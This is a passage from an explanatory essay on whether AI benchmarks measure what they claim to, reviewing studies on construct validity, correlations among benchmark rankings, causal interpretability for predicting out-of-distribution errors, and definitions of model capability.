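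When the test videos showed flight programs that also appeared in training, the first classifier scored 0.943 and the second at most 0.847. On programs not seen in training, their scores fell to 0.408 and 0.648. The first classifier had apparently memorized flight paths, which helps on the usual test but hardly at all on a new path.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the creators of language-model benchmarks address it. They filtered 46,114 articles from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

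| What the article does | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Selects at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, often because they concerned ideas like "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. The reviewers set a fairly low standard for evidence of validity, since they counted cases in which authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want.

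The review separates the ability, the task and the score. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer. A high score shows that a model gets the answers right, but not necessarily that it reasons in several steps.

The choice of items can also limit the conclusions a score supports. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators. These questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so the score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

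These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently examined 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review assessed what the articles report, and a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its creators gave no evidence that it does.

### Whether benchmark rankings fit their names

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the names of benchmarks with how models perform on them. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded four that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings. They analysed the remaining 48, grouping them by the concept each was meant to measure.

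Two benchmarks for the same concept should rank models in a similar order, which is called convergent validity. Benchmarks for different concepts should agree less, which is called discriminant validity. Capability benchmarks generally showed convergent validity but not discriminant validity, because rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks lacked convergent validity. Rankings on two bias benchmarks, two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, or two for detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero.

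The researchers also tested whether one ability score per model could predict its answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate scores could. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate scores improved the AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but by 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Over-refusal benchmarks are meant to measure something that refusal benchmarks miss, and these results suggest that they do.

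Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing one of three answer formats affected rankings about twice as much as sharing a concept did. When the researchers grouped the benchmarks only by whether a language model grades them, sharing a concept no longer made rankings more similar.

BBQ is widely used as a bias benchmark, but that label may not describe what it measures. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ had a correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23) than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. This casts doubt on the claim that the score measures bias, but not on the correct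 answer to the item.

Correlations can't establish what a benchmark measures. Shoe size and vocabulary are different things, but they rise together in children because both increase with age. Reasoning and knowledge scores might likewise rise together because some models are better at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues didn't correct for this. They also point out that weak agreement between safety benchmarks may be reasonable if a concept such as bias has several parts. Their findings did hold separately for models released before and after October 2024.

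### Predicting right answers from internal causes

Neither of these audits looked inside the models. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether internal evidence can predict which answers will be right on unfamiliar inputs. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including IOI.

Their algorithm for IOI has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. They used distributed alignment search to locate this variable in the model on familiar prompts. They then took the values that hold the variable on each unfamiliar prompt, patched them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and checked whether each run gave the name the algorithm predicts. For example, if the variable should be "second name" on the unfamiliar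 prompt, a patched run on a familiar prompt that names Mary and then John should produce "John".

The more reliably the copied values work, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is to be right. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. They compared it with several alternatives, including the model's confidence, which is based on the probabilities it gives to its own output. These are results for four of the ten unfamiliar settings:

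| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | AUC from confidence | AUC from counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IOI, names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Facts about people and places, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions in many subjects, with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

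Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten settings. Probes, small classifiers trained to predict correctness from internal values, did worse when researchers chose the values without regard to their causal role. A probe of the last token in IOI prompts had an AUC of 0.82 on familiar prompts but 0.44 on reworded ones, which is worse than guessing. A probe of the causal variable fell from 0.91 to 0.67.

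This is good evidence for the link Geiger and colleagues draw between implementing an algorithm and handling new cases. But researchers need an algorithm for the task before they can use the method, and it helps less when they have only a rough one. The exam questions share little except their multiple-choice format. On familiar questions, the model's confidence was the better predictor (AUC 0.81 versus 0.79).

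Some internal values in early layers also passed the intervention tests almost perfectly but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. A network can therefore carry out a step the specification requires and still get the answer wrong.

The study defines correct answers independently of the mechanism. The researchers first wrote a function that gives the right answer for each input, then used it to label the model's answers as right or wrong. For a task like IOI, anyone with that function could check the new answers directly. The method would be more useful where answers are hard to check, provided that what researchers learn on familiar prompts still holds in those cases.

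### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe can find information inside a model that has no effect on the model's answers. Su and Zhang distinguish three properties to avoid confusing the presence of information with its use. Let M be some fact about the input, such as how fast a drone is approaching, and let φ be the model's internal values.

- φ encodes M if it carries any information about M.
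- M is decodable from φ if some readout of a chosen type can recover M with a small enough error.
- The model uses M if changing M alone would change its output f:

P(f | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f | do(M = m₂)) for some values m₁ and m₂

Here "do" means that someone sets M by intervention instead of just observing it.

A model's internal value φ can encode a number M even if M can't be decoded from it. Suppose that φ = M², where M is equally likely to be positive or negative. If φ is 9, M could be 3 or −3. Because φ gives the size of M but not its sign, no readout has a smaller average squared error than always guessing 0. Even when a probe can recover M perfectly, the model may not use it. For example, φ could contain both M and an unrelated number Z, while the output depends only on the sign of Z.

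In the drone videos, M was the rate at which the drone's distance changed. The largest positive correlation between M and a readout that combined several features was 0.08. This does not show that the information was missing, because the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, and it missed even strong artificial signals in directions that the readout discarded.

Su and Zhang found that the classifiers' accuracy was consistent with memory of flight programs and with static cues in the images. They didn't change the drone's speed while holding everything else fixed, so by their own definition they haven't directly tested whether the classifiers use speed. Huang and colleagues come closer to such a test, because they change a model's internal values and observe the effect on its answers.

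### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* defines capability in a way meant to exclude accidental success. Its main example is Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get every vase right because he has seen them all before, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. In either case, his perfect score is poor evidence that he can detect forgeries.

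On their account, a model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way of sampling the output, so a failure with one prompt doesn't prove that the capability is missing. "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test with two parts:

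- The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
- The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter.

Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is the correct sum. But if the user changes 23 to 24, the model still answers 57, so it wasn't adding.

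Both parts of the test depend on a task specification. Changing 23 to 24 matters to addition because it changes the correct answer, while writing "plus" instead of "+" doesn't matter because it leaves the answer the same. The account also allows any method that works. If Kevin had a rule of thumb that gave the right verdict on every possible vase, Harding and Sharadin would say he can detect forgeries.

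One view is that benchmarks can't be part of the definition of a capability, because most capabilities have no benchmark, and every benchmark is fixed in advance while the way a model is used varies. Benchmarks are still useful as evidence of a capability.

One difficulty with Harding and Sharadin's procedure is that evaluators discard every output that doesn't count as an attempt. Suppose a copy of BERT always answers "yes" when the words in the two sentences overlap. On the item about the doctor and the lawyer, swapping the names in the second sentence changes the right answer but not the copy's answer, so the evaluators would discard this mistake. If they never tried such a swap on the easier items, they might keep the successes and conclude that the copy can judge implication. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of inputs, but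 evaluators still have to choose the right changes to test.

### Whether behaviour on new items is enough

McCoy and colleagues exposed the overlap rule with new sentences, and Su and Zhang reversed a ranking with new flight programs. Neither result required identifying a circuit inside a model. A simple statistical argument also supports relying on behaviour. A model that gets 1% of a range of inputs wrong has only about a 5% chance of answering 300 random items from that range correctly, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So if a model gets all 300 right, evaluators can be 95% confident that its error rate over the range is below 1%, regardless of its mechanism.

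A random sample can easily miss a rare kind of failure, though. If one item in a thousand swaps subject and object, a random sample of 300 will contain no swaps about 74% of the time. HANS deliberately includes such items, based on guesses about which shortcuts models might learn. Choosing good new items therefore often involves a hypothesis about the mechanism, and looking inside a model can suggest better ones. Evaluators can still judge the answers without knowing whether the hypothesis is true.

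Evidence about how a system works can also mislead people who don't test its behaviour. Reynolds describes companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieve real documents. An independent evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The companies reasoned from a product's design rather than from a circuit, but an explanation of one internal step could lead to similar overconfidence. Internal evidence about a base model might also not apply once a company adds search, filters and human review.

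Behavioural tests can't distinguish between two descriptions of a model that predict the same behaviour in every possible condition. Harding and Sharadin give the example of understanding language and merely being sensitive to which words occur together, if the two would always produce the same outputs. They accept that evaluators may then have to look inside the model and intervene on its representations.

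How much evidence about a model's internals a benchmark needs depends on the claim it is used to support. A fair sample of school word problems is enough to show whether a model will answer such problems correctly. But correct answers alone are weak evidence that the model reaches them by reasoning in several steps if a shortcut could produce the same answers.
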